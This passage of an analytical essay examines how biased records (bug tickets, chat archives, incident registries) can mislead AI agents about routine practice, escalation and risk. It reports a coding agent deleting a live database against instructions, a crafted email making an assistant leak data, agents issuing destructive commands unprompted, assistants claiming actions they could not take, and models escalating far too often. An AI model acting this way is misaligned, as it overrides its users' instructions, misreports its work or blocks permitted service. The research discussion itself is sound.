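These audits measure how often harm is recorded but not how often routine care is, so they can't supply every number in the odds formula. They suggest that the retailer's 90% record rate for exceptions would be far too high for a workplace where staff regard many bad outcomes as normal. Airlines can compare reports with observations of normal flights, but most companies have no equivalent.

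### What a ticket leaves out

The record of a case can omit most of what happened. In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, a 2009 study at Microsoft, Aranda and Venolia reconstructed the histories of ten software bugs, nine chosen at random from recently closed bugs and one that had come through customer support. They started with the bug record, then added emails and other stored documents, and finally interviewed 26 people who had worked on the bugs. At each stage they listed the events they could identify. Their figures for the ten bugs add up to the following totals.

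| Evidence used | Events found | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reading of the bug record | 103 | 17% |
| Automated analysis of emails and other repositories as well | 315 | 51% |
| A researcher's own reading of all this material as well | 519 | 84% |
| Interviews as well | 617 | 100% |

The three most complicated bugs accounted for 499 of the 617 events, and their records contained only 47 of these, or 9%. The records for the other seven bugs contained almost half of their events. An exception may be much more likely than a routine case to get a ticket, but if it is complicated, the ticket may leave out most of what happened.

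An agent that can read only tickets has roughly the information in the table's first row. Adding emails could help a great deal, and a current language model can probably do much of the reading that needed a human researcher in 2009. The agent still couldn't recover the 98 events that emerged only in interviews. Some of these gaps concern the reasons for a decision, which an agent would need to handle the next case well. For example, the researchers had to ask people why a triage group decided not to fix one bug.

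The records were also wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all ten. One bug was mislabeled "Won't Fix" instead of "By Design". Two others stayed open long after staff had resolved them because the person responsible forgot to close them. An agent that used closing dates to learn how long repairs take would overestimate the time for both.

Aranda and Venolia also surveyed Microsoft staff about the last bug each had helped to resolve. The person named as the bug's owner had driven its resolution in only 34% of cases, and in 11% had nothing to do with it. Respondents said the root cause was recorded incompletely, inaccurately or not at all in 26% of records. Only 110 of the 1,500 people invited replied, so these percentages are rough. The study also doesn't cover bugs that never got a record, since the researchers started from the database.

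An auditor at the retailer could use this approach on a small scale. After checking whether a sampled refund left a record, the auditor could ask the clerk and manager what had happened and note what the record omits. People forget quickly, so recent cases are best. Aranda and Venolia used bugs closed within the previous two weeks.

### Which bug fixes developers link to their reports

Bird and colleagues studied a much larger set of cases. Software projects keep one database of reported bugs and another of changes to the code. A developer who fixes a bug can cite its number in the message describing the change, but the projects in the study didn't require this. Researchers who want to predict where bugs will occur need these links to find the faulty code, so they learn only from the linked bugs. Bird and colleagues used the bug database as the complete list of fixed bugs, so they could calculate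 how often each kind of bug had a link.

Developers of the Apache web server had linked 686 of 1,383 fixed bugs, or about half, while those of the OpenOffice suite had linked only 8%. Apache's developers had linked 63% of minor bugs but only 15% of "blockers", the most severe category, although the researchers had expected them to take more care over severe bugs. By the odds formula, the ratio of minor bugs to blockers was therefore about four times as high in the linked data as among all fixed bugs. The researchers found the same trend in Gnome, a desktop system for Linux, and in their own data on Eclipse, a programming tool.

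The linked bugs in the Eclipse data also overrepresented experienced people. The typical person who closed a linked bug had already closed 457 others, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs. An agent that learned from linked fixes would mostly see how experienced people work. That might give it better examples, but it would learn less about beginners' mistakes. AspectJ, a smaller project, was the only one where the researchers found no bias on any feature they tested. Three people had closed 81% of its bugs, and they seem to have linked all kinds equally often.

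The researchers used BugCache, a program that predicts which parts of the code will contain bugs, to test whether such bias affects predictions. When they trained it on all the linked Eclipse bugs, it found around 90% of the bugs in every severity category. When they trained it only on minor bugs, it did better on minor bugs than on severe ones, and training it only on critical bugs had the opposite effect. When they trained it only on bugs closed by experienced people, it did poorly on those closed by inexperienced people. These training sets were much more lopsided than real ones, although a less lopsided set produced a weaker effect in the same direction. The researchers also had no unbiased set of bugs to test the program on.

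### Evidence that the bias may matter little

*A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (Nguyen, Adams and Hassan, 2010) repeated the comparison for IBM's Jazz project, where the software required developers to link each change to an issue. Of 9,462 fixed defects, 85% had a link. The linked defects had almost the same mix of severities as the whole set, but experienced developers were still overrepresented among them. The researchers read 50 of the fixed but unlinked issues and found that about half had apparently disappeared as a side effect of some other change, so there was often no separate fix to link.

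Nguyen and colleagues also concluded that prediction models would work almost as well even if tasks and requests for new features were counted as bugs. They counted the issues linked to each package of code with and without these items, and the two sets of counts had correlations of 0.94 and 0.97, depending on the method. They did not train a prediction model on data with missing links, which are a different error, so their result doesn't contradict the BugCache experiment. Tantithamthavorn (2017) likewise found that mislabeled issues did not affect the precision of prediction models. Precision is the share of flagged code that is in fact faulty, so it doesn't show how much faulty code a model misses.

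Rahman, Posnett and colleagues (2013) address missing data more directly in *Sample size vs. bias in defect prediction*. They drew many samples of varying size and bias from a dataset with relatively little bias. Sample size affected prediction performance at least as much as the direction of the bias did. It mattered much more for some measures, including the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen faulty file above a randomly chosen sound one. On this evidence, someone who wants to rank files by risk may do better with a large biased archive than with a small representative one.

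The AUC depends only on how a model ranks the files. A model that gave every file ten times its true probability of a bug would still rank the files correctly and have a good AUC. So Rahman and colleagues' result is compatible with large errors in the probabilities.

### When the ranking survives and the probabilities do not

The odds formula shows why a biased archive can leave the ranking intact. Suppose a model uses features such as a refund's amount and the days since purchase to estimate how likely the refund is to be an exception. If the record rate depends only on the outcome, with 90% of exceptions and 1% of routine refunds leaving a discussion, then the odds the model learns from the archive are 90 times the true odds for every refund, so the refunds stay in the same order.

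A logistic model expresses the logarithm of the odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Multiplying all the odds by 90 adds the natural logarithm of 90, about 4.5, to the constant and leaves the weights unchanged. The model therefore ranks the refunds in the same order, but its probabilities are far too high.

| True probability of an exception | Probability learned from the archive |
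|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15% |
| 2% | 65% |
| 10% | 91% |

If the retailer's managers have time to check 100 refunds a week, the model can still pick the 100 most likely to be exceptions. But if an agent sends them every refund the model rates as more likely than not to be an exception, it will send all those with a true probability above about 1.1%. Someone who has audited the record rates can subtract the 4.5 from the model's log-odds to recover the correct probabilities.

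The ranking can fail when the record rate also depends on the features. Suppose 2% of refunds at one branch are exceptions, and its staff discuss 90% of them in the chat. At another branch, 4% of refunds are exceptions, but the manager prefers the phone, so only 5% of them are discussed in the chat. Both branches record 1% of routine refunds. A model trained on the archive will estimate the probability of an exception at 65% for the first branch and 17% for the second, although exceptions are twice as common at the second.

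Whether a bug is linked depends on its severity and on who fixed it, and both may be related to where in the code the bug occurs. Bird and colleagues' concern is therefore reasonable even for ranking, while Rahman and colleagues' result is more reassuring when the record rate varies little with the features a model uses. The algebra covers logistic models, and extending it to fine-tuned language models is an inference. To find out which situation applies, an auditor has to calculate record rates for each branch, product type and range of amounts, not just for exceptions and routine refunds overall.

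## What an agent learns about normal practice

Unlike an auditor who knows the record rates, an agent usually can't correct for what the archive leaves out. At the hypothetical retailer, the agent might therefore treat exceptions as common, escalate too many cases to someone with more authority or expertise, add checks that nobody performs, or miss steps too ordinary to mention.

### How the errors could arise at the refund desk

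Suppose a customer returns a coat after ten days, with a receipt. A clerk would scan the receipt, check the coat for damage and pay the refund, without writing anything down. An agent handling the same request could go wrong.

| Error | Under retrieval | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Treating exceptions as common | The search finds old disputes about coats, so the agent looks for a problem with this one | The model expects about two refunds in three to be exceptions |
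| Escalating too often | Most of the passages end with a manager's decision, so the agent asks a manager | Asking a manager becomes the model's usual response to a refund request |
| Adding checks | In one passage a manager wanted a bank statement, so the agent asks this customer for one | The model asks for bank statements about as often as the archived discussions do |
| Missing ordinary steps | No passage mentions looking the coat over, so the agent pays without an inspection | The model has seen many approvals with no inspection before them, and produces more of the same |

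The third error can be large even if the check is rare. If managers request a bank statement for half of all exceptions and for no other refunds, they request it for 100 of the retailer's 10,000 refunds, or 1%. But the request would appear in 90 of the 278 archived discussions, or 32%.

When an agent retrieves records from the archive, its errors depend on which passages the search finds. Fine-tuning an agent on the archive can lead to errors in any refund, including refunds unlike any in the archive. These are predictions so far, and researchers have tested parts of them, mostly on language models outside any workplace.

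### Language models and unstated facts

The concern predates today's language models. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme compared how often phrases occur in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times, so a program that treated the counts as real-world frequencies would estimate that people are late 94% of the time.

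A language model does more than count phrases, and it can combine hints from many texts. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether this was enough to overcome reporting bias in three models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They compared the models' scores for various actions with estimates of how often people do them. The models did better than the text counts on some frequent actions, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. Overall, all three models were further from the estimated frequencies than the raw counts were. The comparison is rough, since a model's score for a word isn't meant as an estimate of how often something happens.

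Color allows a cleaner test, because researchers can ask people what color things usually are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected such judgments for 521 common objects. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". The models they tested were trained on similar text, and the models' answers correlated more strongly with the text counts than with people's judgments. On average, the models amplified the bias by about 5% for objects with one typical color and 6% for objects with a few.

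Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues found in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) that much larger models overcame part of this bias. After seeing five examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM named the right color for 82% and 81% of objects with one typical color. Text counts gave the right answer for 44%, and the best small model for 43%. As the models grew, their answers came to match people's judgments more closely than they matched the text counts.

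Liu and colleagues warn against generalizing from this one task. They also used counts of two- and three-word phrases, which would miss longer passages from which the large models may have learned typical colors. Such passages would still help a model trained on the whole internet, where someone has written that bananas are yellow. They would help less with learning how one shop handles coats, since nobody may have written that down.

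### What people leave out of image captions

The most detailed study of this kind concerns vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used theories of conversation, including Grice's maxim, to predict four kinds of information that people would leave out of captions:

- Spatial relations. People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", which would give the position an importance it doesn't have.
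- Time. Nobody adds to a picture of a boy throwing a ball that the ball will fall afterwards.
- Counts. "A group of cats" is easier to write than "six cats", and few readers care about the number.
- Negation. There is normally no reason to mention that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots.

To check the prediction, the researchers searched several training datasets for terms such as "left of", "before", "six" and "not". They read 100 hits of each kind per dataset to estimate how many were relevant, which excluded captions like "jeans under $25". In LAION, a collection of about two billion web captions, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation, whereas the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

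They next tested whether models could choose captions that depended on this information. For one family, OpenCLIP, they compared 32 models that differed in size, amount of training data and length of training. Greater scale didn't improve performance on spatial relations or time, and barely improved it on negation. It did help with counting, the most common of the four in the training data, but matching people would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing power. On negation, the OpenCLIP models trained on English captions scored 12% to 13%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they ignored the word "not". Adding translated captions from other languages made a model worse on three of the four tests.

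The evidence about scale comes mainly from this one family. Commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on spatial relations and 65% on negation, compared with 100% for people. The developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so it's unclear whether scale or deliberately collected examples led to the higher scores. The study included no models newer than 2024, and current ones may well be closer to human accuracy.

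These results don't contradict the ones about color. Kamath and colleagues set color aside because it carries over easily from one object to another. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same black, but "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". A company's unwritten routines are probably more like "before" than like color, because an agent that knows how staff handle refunds can infer little about how they handle deliveries.

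The researchers also found that people supply the missing information when asked. They had people caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. One set of instructions, from the older COCO dataset, included no requests for the four kinds of information, and another included requests for all four.

| Kind of information | Share of LAION captions | Captions under COCO's instructions | Captions when asked for all four |
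|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 8% | 14% |
| Counts | 1.7% | 23% | 39% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 2% | 52% |
| Time | 0.2% | 2% | 44% |

People added only what the instructions mentioned. When a newer dataset's instructions asked for counts and positions, 43% of captions contained a count, but only 1% contained a reference to time. When captions had to be at least 50 words long, people wrote more about counts and positions, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation or a reference to time. Longer tickets might similarly include more about the dispute and still nothing about the ordinary steps.

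Asking for the information seems to help models too, though the measured gain was small. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its score on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary training data. The researchers took the counting examples from an existing dataset because they didn't have the means to collect new captions on that scale.

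Captions written by a language model had similar gaps. A company therefore can't assume that having a model write more tickets in the same style will fill the gaps in its archive.

### What a capable model already knows

A retailer could reasonably object that an archive full of exceptions is efficient rather than biased, because a current model doesn't need the archive to learn how refunds work. It was trained on consumer guides, retail manuals and many accounts of shopping, and has already learned that most refunds go through without an argument. On this view, the model lacks only the unusual cases, and the archive supplies them.

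Gordon and Van Durme point out that a reader can also work out the rule from an exception by applying Grice's maxim in reverse. If a manager writes "five weeks is too late, but refund it anyway," the reader can infer that the usual limit is shorter than five weeks. The color results also support the objection, and today's models are far more capable than the ones Liu and colleagues tested.

The objection is probably right about practices that most firms share. An agent is unlikely to forget that a shop should get the coat back before it refunds the customer, even if no ticket mentions this. But some older evidence suggests a limit. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) found that five models almost always preferred possible events to impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one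 was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Choosing how to handle a refund is a problem of the second kind, since checking a bank statement is always possible and the agent has to judge whether anyone does it. Newer models would probably do better on this test, though.

General knowledge is much less useful for local practice. Suppose two shops have the same thirty-day return policy. At one, clerks ask a manager about any return after day 30. At the other, clerks have accepted returns for up to five weeks for so long that nobody asks. An agent can't learn from general reading which shop it works for. It can't learn this from the second shop's archive either, because nobody discusses a habit that everyone accepts. The second shop's agent would probably follow the written policy and ask a manager about every return after day 30.

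Corrections from staff may not fill this gap. *ESCROW* (2026), a study of agents that apply company policies to business documents, reports that experts flag a wrong case and give the correct output, but don't state the general rule behind it. At the second shop, a manager might tell the agent to pay a particular refund without saying whether the reason was the five-week habit, the customer or the coat.

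A direct test of the objection would compare a model's expectations about one firm with observations of what staff there actually do. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) studied how a model chooses actions under constructed company policies, and it identifies evaluation on real policies as the validation it most needs.

### Support tickets and requests only staff can fulfill

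Some evidence about local practice comes from Purdue University's Rosen Center for Advanced Computing, which runs shared supercomputers for researchers. In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) describe an assistant they built from the center's user guides and 15,268 support tickets. Many of the recorded solutions were changes that only staff could make to accounts, storage or allocations of computing time.

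Tickets should over-represent requests that only staff can fulfill, because a researcher who finds the right command in a guide doesn't need to write to anyone, whereas one who needs more storage has to ask. This is an inference, because Barezi and colleagues don't report the share of such tickets or how many problems users solved alone. The selection is also far from complete. They write that most questions reaching such help desks already have an answer in a guide or an older ticket, and that users file new tickets because the guides are hard to navigate.

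In one example, a staff member tells a user, "I've added you to the standby queue". An assistant trained on such replies will claim to have granted access that it has no power to grant. Barezi and colleagues considered this kind of "faithful reproduction of the wrong thing" a larger risk than invented facts. They had a language model rewrite the replies as advice on how to request a change, then filtered out those that still claimed an action. Their first filter missed about 3% of these. The retailer's agent could likewise tell a customer "I've approved this", because managers write that in the chat.

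The researchers also left out 1,153 tickets that a model judged unresolved. This is sensible if the aim is to collect good answers, but it means the assistant learned only from problems that staff had apparently solved. It would have seen few cases where the right response was to admit that nobody knew.

The study also gives some indication of how much local records add to general knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B, a small general model, on the edited tickets. On 400 tickets that neither model had seen, the original scored 0.06 on a measure of similarity to the staff's solutions, and the copy scored 0.27. Part of the gain was probably style, since the copy had learned to write like the answers used for scoring. Two other models rated the answers' correctness from 1 to 5. One rated the copy 0.79 points higher than the original, while the other rated it 0.13 points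 lower. The researchers couldn't send tickets outside the university, so they didn't test a leading commercial model, which might have needed the local records less.

All 400 test questions also came from tickets. A good score therefore shows that the assistant can match staff on problems that led someone to write in, but it is weak evidence of how well the assistant handles problems that users normally solve themselves.

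### Copying stored cases

Even an agent that knows the usual practice may not follow it when it retrieves a record of an unusual case. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieved records of earlier tasks as examples. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but the pattern also appeared with the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

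Copying stored cases helps an agent if the cases are good examples. One study compared a small, fixed memory of correct examples with a memory that also stored everything the agent did, and with one that stored only results matching the known right answer.

| Success rate | Fixed memory | Store everything | Store only correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
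| Network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

For two of the three agents, storing everything was clearly worse than storing nothing new. The researchers also tested a version of the driving agent that retrieved the same examples, but with correct paths in place of the stored ones. The agent that stored everything did worse than this version from the start, and the gap widened over time, so the content of the examples was affecting its decisions.

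These memories contained the agents' own work, so the experiments don't show how closely an agent would copy a manager's decision from an old chat. The experiments also dealt with wrong answers, whereas the managers may have decided all 180 exceptions in the retailer's archive correctly. Copying one of those decisions into an ordinary refund would still be a mistake. The archive has so few routine refunds that the closest match to an ordinary request may well be a dispute.

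Some agents also write down general rules they infer from past cases. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested such rules on simulated household, shopping and science tasks with three models. Adding the rules to stored records of past runs lowered the success rate in seven of nine combinations of task and model. With Llama-4-Scout, for instance, success on the shopping tasks fell from 45% to 35%. Bad rules may not be the only reason, since the rules and records shared limited space in the model's input.

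Wang and colleagues describe how a bad rule can come back after it is deleted. The agent follows the rule and stores the results in memory, then later infers the same rule from those results. The researchers found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, though they don't claim to have proved it.

The retailer could get a similar loop if its agent's escalations enter the archive. Suppose the agent wrongly infers that refunds need a manager's approval and escalates 10% of the 9,800 routine ones. That adds 980 discussions with a manager to the usual 180 about exceptions, while the other routine refunds produce about 88 discussions without a manager. A manager would then appear in 93% of the new discussions, compared with 65% if only exceptions had been escalated. An agent trained on these discussions would have even more reason to escalate.

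### Escalating too often

Whether an agent escalates too often depends on what its mistakes cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule for an agent that estimates its own chance of being right. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, it should escalate when

chance of being right < 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of a mistake)

If a wrong refund costs the retailer four times as much as a manager's review, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Suppose paying is right for every routine refund and wrong for every exception, and the agent can't tell from a request which kind it is. Paying is then right 98% of the time, so the agent should pay. If it took the archive's 65% as the true share of exceptions, it would estimate its chance of being right at 35% and escalate every request. The retailer would pay for 10,000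 reviews to avoid 200 wrong refunds, which cost as much as 800 reviews.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight models escalate decisions, using records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Each model made a prediction, with a hint that stated how accurate such predictions were, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. All eight escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but they differed greatly in how often they escalated at a given accuracy. According to lines fitted to the results, four of the eight would still escalate more than half of the time at 90% accuracy. GPT-5-mini would escalate half of the time at 53% accuracy and GPT-5-nano at 91%, though both are from the same family.

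The basic test didn't state any costs, so a 91% threshold isn't necessarily too cautious. It would be right if a mistake cost about 11 times as much as an escalation, but far too high for the retailer's refunds.

These tests involved no archive, so a model can escalate often without having learned to do so from tickets. A retailer whose agent keeps asking managers for approval would need to test the same model without the archive before blaming the records. Fine-tuning can change the habit, however. One model made the cheaper choice in 62% of cases at first, and in nearly all of them after DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained it on worked examples of the cost calculation. Training on a skewed set of tickets might shift a model's threshold for escalating in the wrong direction just as easily, but there appears to be no published test of this.

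A well-designed agent can keep needless escalations low, at least in some settings. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions bank customers and routes their cases. More than 90% of its handoffs were warranted, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have. The share of handoffs that are warranted depends on how many cases need one. If half did, an agent with exactly 90% on both measures would mistakenly hand off 10% of the cases that didn't. With the same error rates at the retailer, where only 2% of refunds are exceptions, about 85% of its handoffs would be needless.

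An archive can also teach an agent to escalate too little. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of how New York City classifies complaints, notes that areas with fewer past escalations have fewer recorded defects. Fewer escalations meant fewer opportunities to record defects, so these areas aren't necessarily safer.

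## What an agent learns about acceptable risk

An archive can make a piece of work look far more dangerous or far safer than it is. Suppose clerks at the hypothetical retailer refund online orders as soon as the courier collects the returned parcel, without waiting to open it. They do this 1,000 times, and 10 of the boxes turn out to be empty, so the shortcut's true failure rate is 1%.

| | Failures | Uneventful uses | Apparent failure rate |
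|---|---|---|---|
| In the work | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| In the chat | 9 (90%) | 9.9 (1%) | 48% |
| In the weekly reports | 2 (20%) | 495 (50%) | 0.4% |

In the chat, clerks ask what to do about an empty box but hardly ever mention a refund that went well. In their weekly reports to head office, they list quick refunds to show how fast they work, but most would rather not mention the ones that lost money. In terms of the odds formula, failures are 90 times as likely as uneventful uses to enter the chat, but only 0.4 times as likely to enter the reports. An archive with both sources would contain 11 records of failures and about 505 of uneventful uses, a failure rate of about 2%. This is fairly close to the true rate only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

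Either error can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the shortcut saves $2 in staff time and a failure costs the price of the coat. The shortcut is worthwhile if the failure rate is below $2 divided by the price. For a $100 coat the limit is 2%, so the clerks are right to use the shortcut, but an agent that relied on the chat would refuse to use it. For a $300 coat the limit is about 0.7%, so someone should open the box first, but an agent that relied on the weekly reports would pay without opening it.

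A capable model may discount the chat because people mostly write there when something goes wrong. It would still have to estimate how much to discount it, and the weekly reports need a correction in the opposite direction. No published study appears to measure how much such an archive changes the risks an agent takes. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) argues that an agent whose memory holds only successes will overestimate its chances of success and prefer brittle plans, but it bases this on statistical reasoning rather than an experiment.

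### Incidents without a denominator

Incident collections usually don't count the occasions when nothing went wrong, so they lack the denominator of a failure rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) therefore lists this denominator among the data researchers would need to turn counts of harm into rates.

A current example is the Agent Incident Registry (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a public catalog of 487 events involving AI agents and related systems, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. It distinguishes events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry counts this as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted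 email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but nobody had documented harm to a customer.

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. That share depends mostly on how events became public, as the figures for the full catalog show, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures hurt someone.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
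|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) |

If there had been twice as many responsible disclosures, and the same share of them had involved harm, the overall share would have been 27% instead of 38%, even though no agent would have been safer. A few prolific publishers also have a large influence on the results. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that supplied the most records, the 24% rose to 40%.

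Among the 336 registry records, the share with realized harm also rises with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But more than 90% of the records about assistants are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, they got 42%, 34% and 45%. Neither set of figures establishes whether autonomy is dangerous, because the registry has no count of how many systems of each kind are in use or how often they run.

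People also seldom report controls that work. The sources for 390 of the 487 records include nothing about whether a safeguard held. An agent that learned from the other 97 might conclude that approval steps and access limits usually fail.

The registry is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a test of whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. All 1,054 of InjecAgent's cases involve an attacker, whereas the registry includes 92 failures without one, such as destructive commands that an agent issued unprompted. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products, but InjecAgent omits failures without an attacker however often they happen.

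Other collections of AI incidents have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. OpenAI also has a huge number of users and heavy press coverage, so the count can't show whether its products are riskier per use. Collections also overrepresent sudden events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a single event to report. A retailer's archive could similarly record every empty box but not the customers who gradually stopped shopping there because refunds took too long.

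A usage figure solves only part of the problem, because the share of incidents that get recorded may change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to compare AI use with incidents and describes two opposite effects on reporting. Greater public attention leads to more reports, so incidents can appear to grow with use even if AI has not become more dangerous. But as AI becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage.

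### Precautions missing from the records

Even an archive that includes every case can mislead an agent if it omits what people did to prevent harm. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they did better than the average patient. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have deprived asthma patients of the care that had kept their death rate low.

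Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found the same pattern with a newer method in the records of 14,199 of the patients. The data described each patient by 46 features from the medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but did not show whether the patient received intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, suggests that people with asthma also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, which may be another precaution the data did not record.

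The original project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team chose not to use them on patients. Although it could have corrected them for asthma, nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received extra care and therefore looked safe to send home. The newer method produces a separate graph for each feature, so an expert can see a suspicious pattern and remove it. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which both appeared to lower the risk of death. The records couldn't confirm this, so someone would have to find out how hospitals treated such patients. Fine-tuned language models are more like the neural networks, since nobody can look through a list of their rules.

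Missing data caused a related problem. The newer model rated patients as safer if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage. Doctors probably didn't order the test for people who seemed healthy, so the blank reflected a doctor's judgment. An agent at the refund desk could similarly learn that refunds without an identity check are safe, even though clerks had skipped the check only for customers they knew.

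Without the lost information, an agent can greatly underestimate the risk of removing a safeguard. Srivastava and Sah give an invented example of a lender whose AI system decides 1,000 credit applications a month and makes a mistake in 30 of them. When human reviewers catch 85% of the mistakes, an average of 4.5 cause harm, compared with 25.5 under minimal oversight. An agent that read only the harm reports from the period with human review would estimate the risk at 0.45% per application. If it dropped the review because the risk seemed low, the rate would rise to 2.55%, almost six times as high. Weighting the cases by their record rates wouldn't prevent this, even if every harmful mistake had a report. The agent would also need records of the mistakes that the reviewers caught.

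### Outcomes known only for approved cases

A company usually finds out whether an action was risky only if somebody approved it. If a manager refuses a refund, nobody learns whether paying it would have lost money. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same problem in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person, and judges don't choose whom to release at random.

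D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. If an AI system would have rejected someone the loan officers had approved, the company could easily check whether that borrower had repaid. It had no such check on applicants the system would have approved but the officers had rejected, because they never received a loan. The officers might also have noticed something about an applicant that they never wrote down, so the company couldn't safely assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with similar records.

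Suppose the retailer's managers approve 150 of the 200 exceptions and refuse 50. Three of the approved refunds (2%) turn out to be fraudulent. An agent might take 2% as the risk of exceptions in general and approve all 200. But anywhere from none to all of the 50 refused requests could be fraudulent, so the true rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 26.5%. This range is 25 percentage points wide because the managers refused 25% of the exceptions that the agent would approve.

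The retailer can learn more if some managers are stricter than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a method called contraction, which starts with the cases of the most lenient decision-maker because these have the most known outcomes. The model refuses more of these cases until its approval rate matches a stricter decision-maker's, and the researchers then compare the failure rates of the two. The comparison is fair only if both decision-makers received similar cases.

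Contraction can't help with a kind of refund that every manager refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that a model can learn from decision-makers' agreement when there is reason to think it comes from expertise. The retailer's agent could then treat such refunds as risky even though nobody has seen one go wrong. But if the managers agreed because they shared a prejudice about certain customers, the agent would learn that prejudice.

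### Success stories and near misses

The organizational researcher Jerker Denrell argues that studying only successful companies makes risky strategies look better than they are. Bold companies, he told Krakovsky (2004), tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious ones stay near the average. Suppose that half of 100 bold companies gain 20% and the other half lose 20% and close, while 100 cautious companies all break even. Both strategies return zero on average, but the surviving bold companies have gained 20% and the cautious ones nothing. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models that learn only from software startups that survived.

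More data on failures wouldn't remove all the bias. According to Krakovsky, Denrell also says that people describe much the same conduct as visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't. If an archive consists largely of reports written afterwards, an agent may learn that reckless decisions fail without learning how to recognize one beforehand. Emails from before the outcome was clear would better show how the decision looked at the time.

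People also misjudge near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, but significantly differently after a failure, even though only chance had prevented failure in the near miss.

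In further experiments, people who had information about near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt the risk was lower but did not necessarily think failure was less probable. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from associations, whereas people work out a probability by applying rules.

These experiments tested people, so they don't show that an agent would react to a near miss the same way. But they do suggest that the records an agent receives may mislabel near misses. A company may describe every near miss in its project reviews and still file them all as successes. An agent that counted successes would then treat the near misses as evidence that the work was safe.

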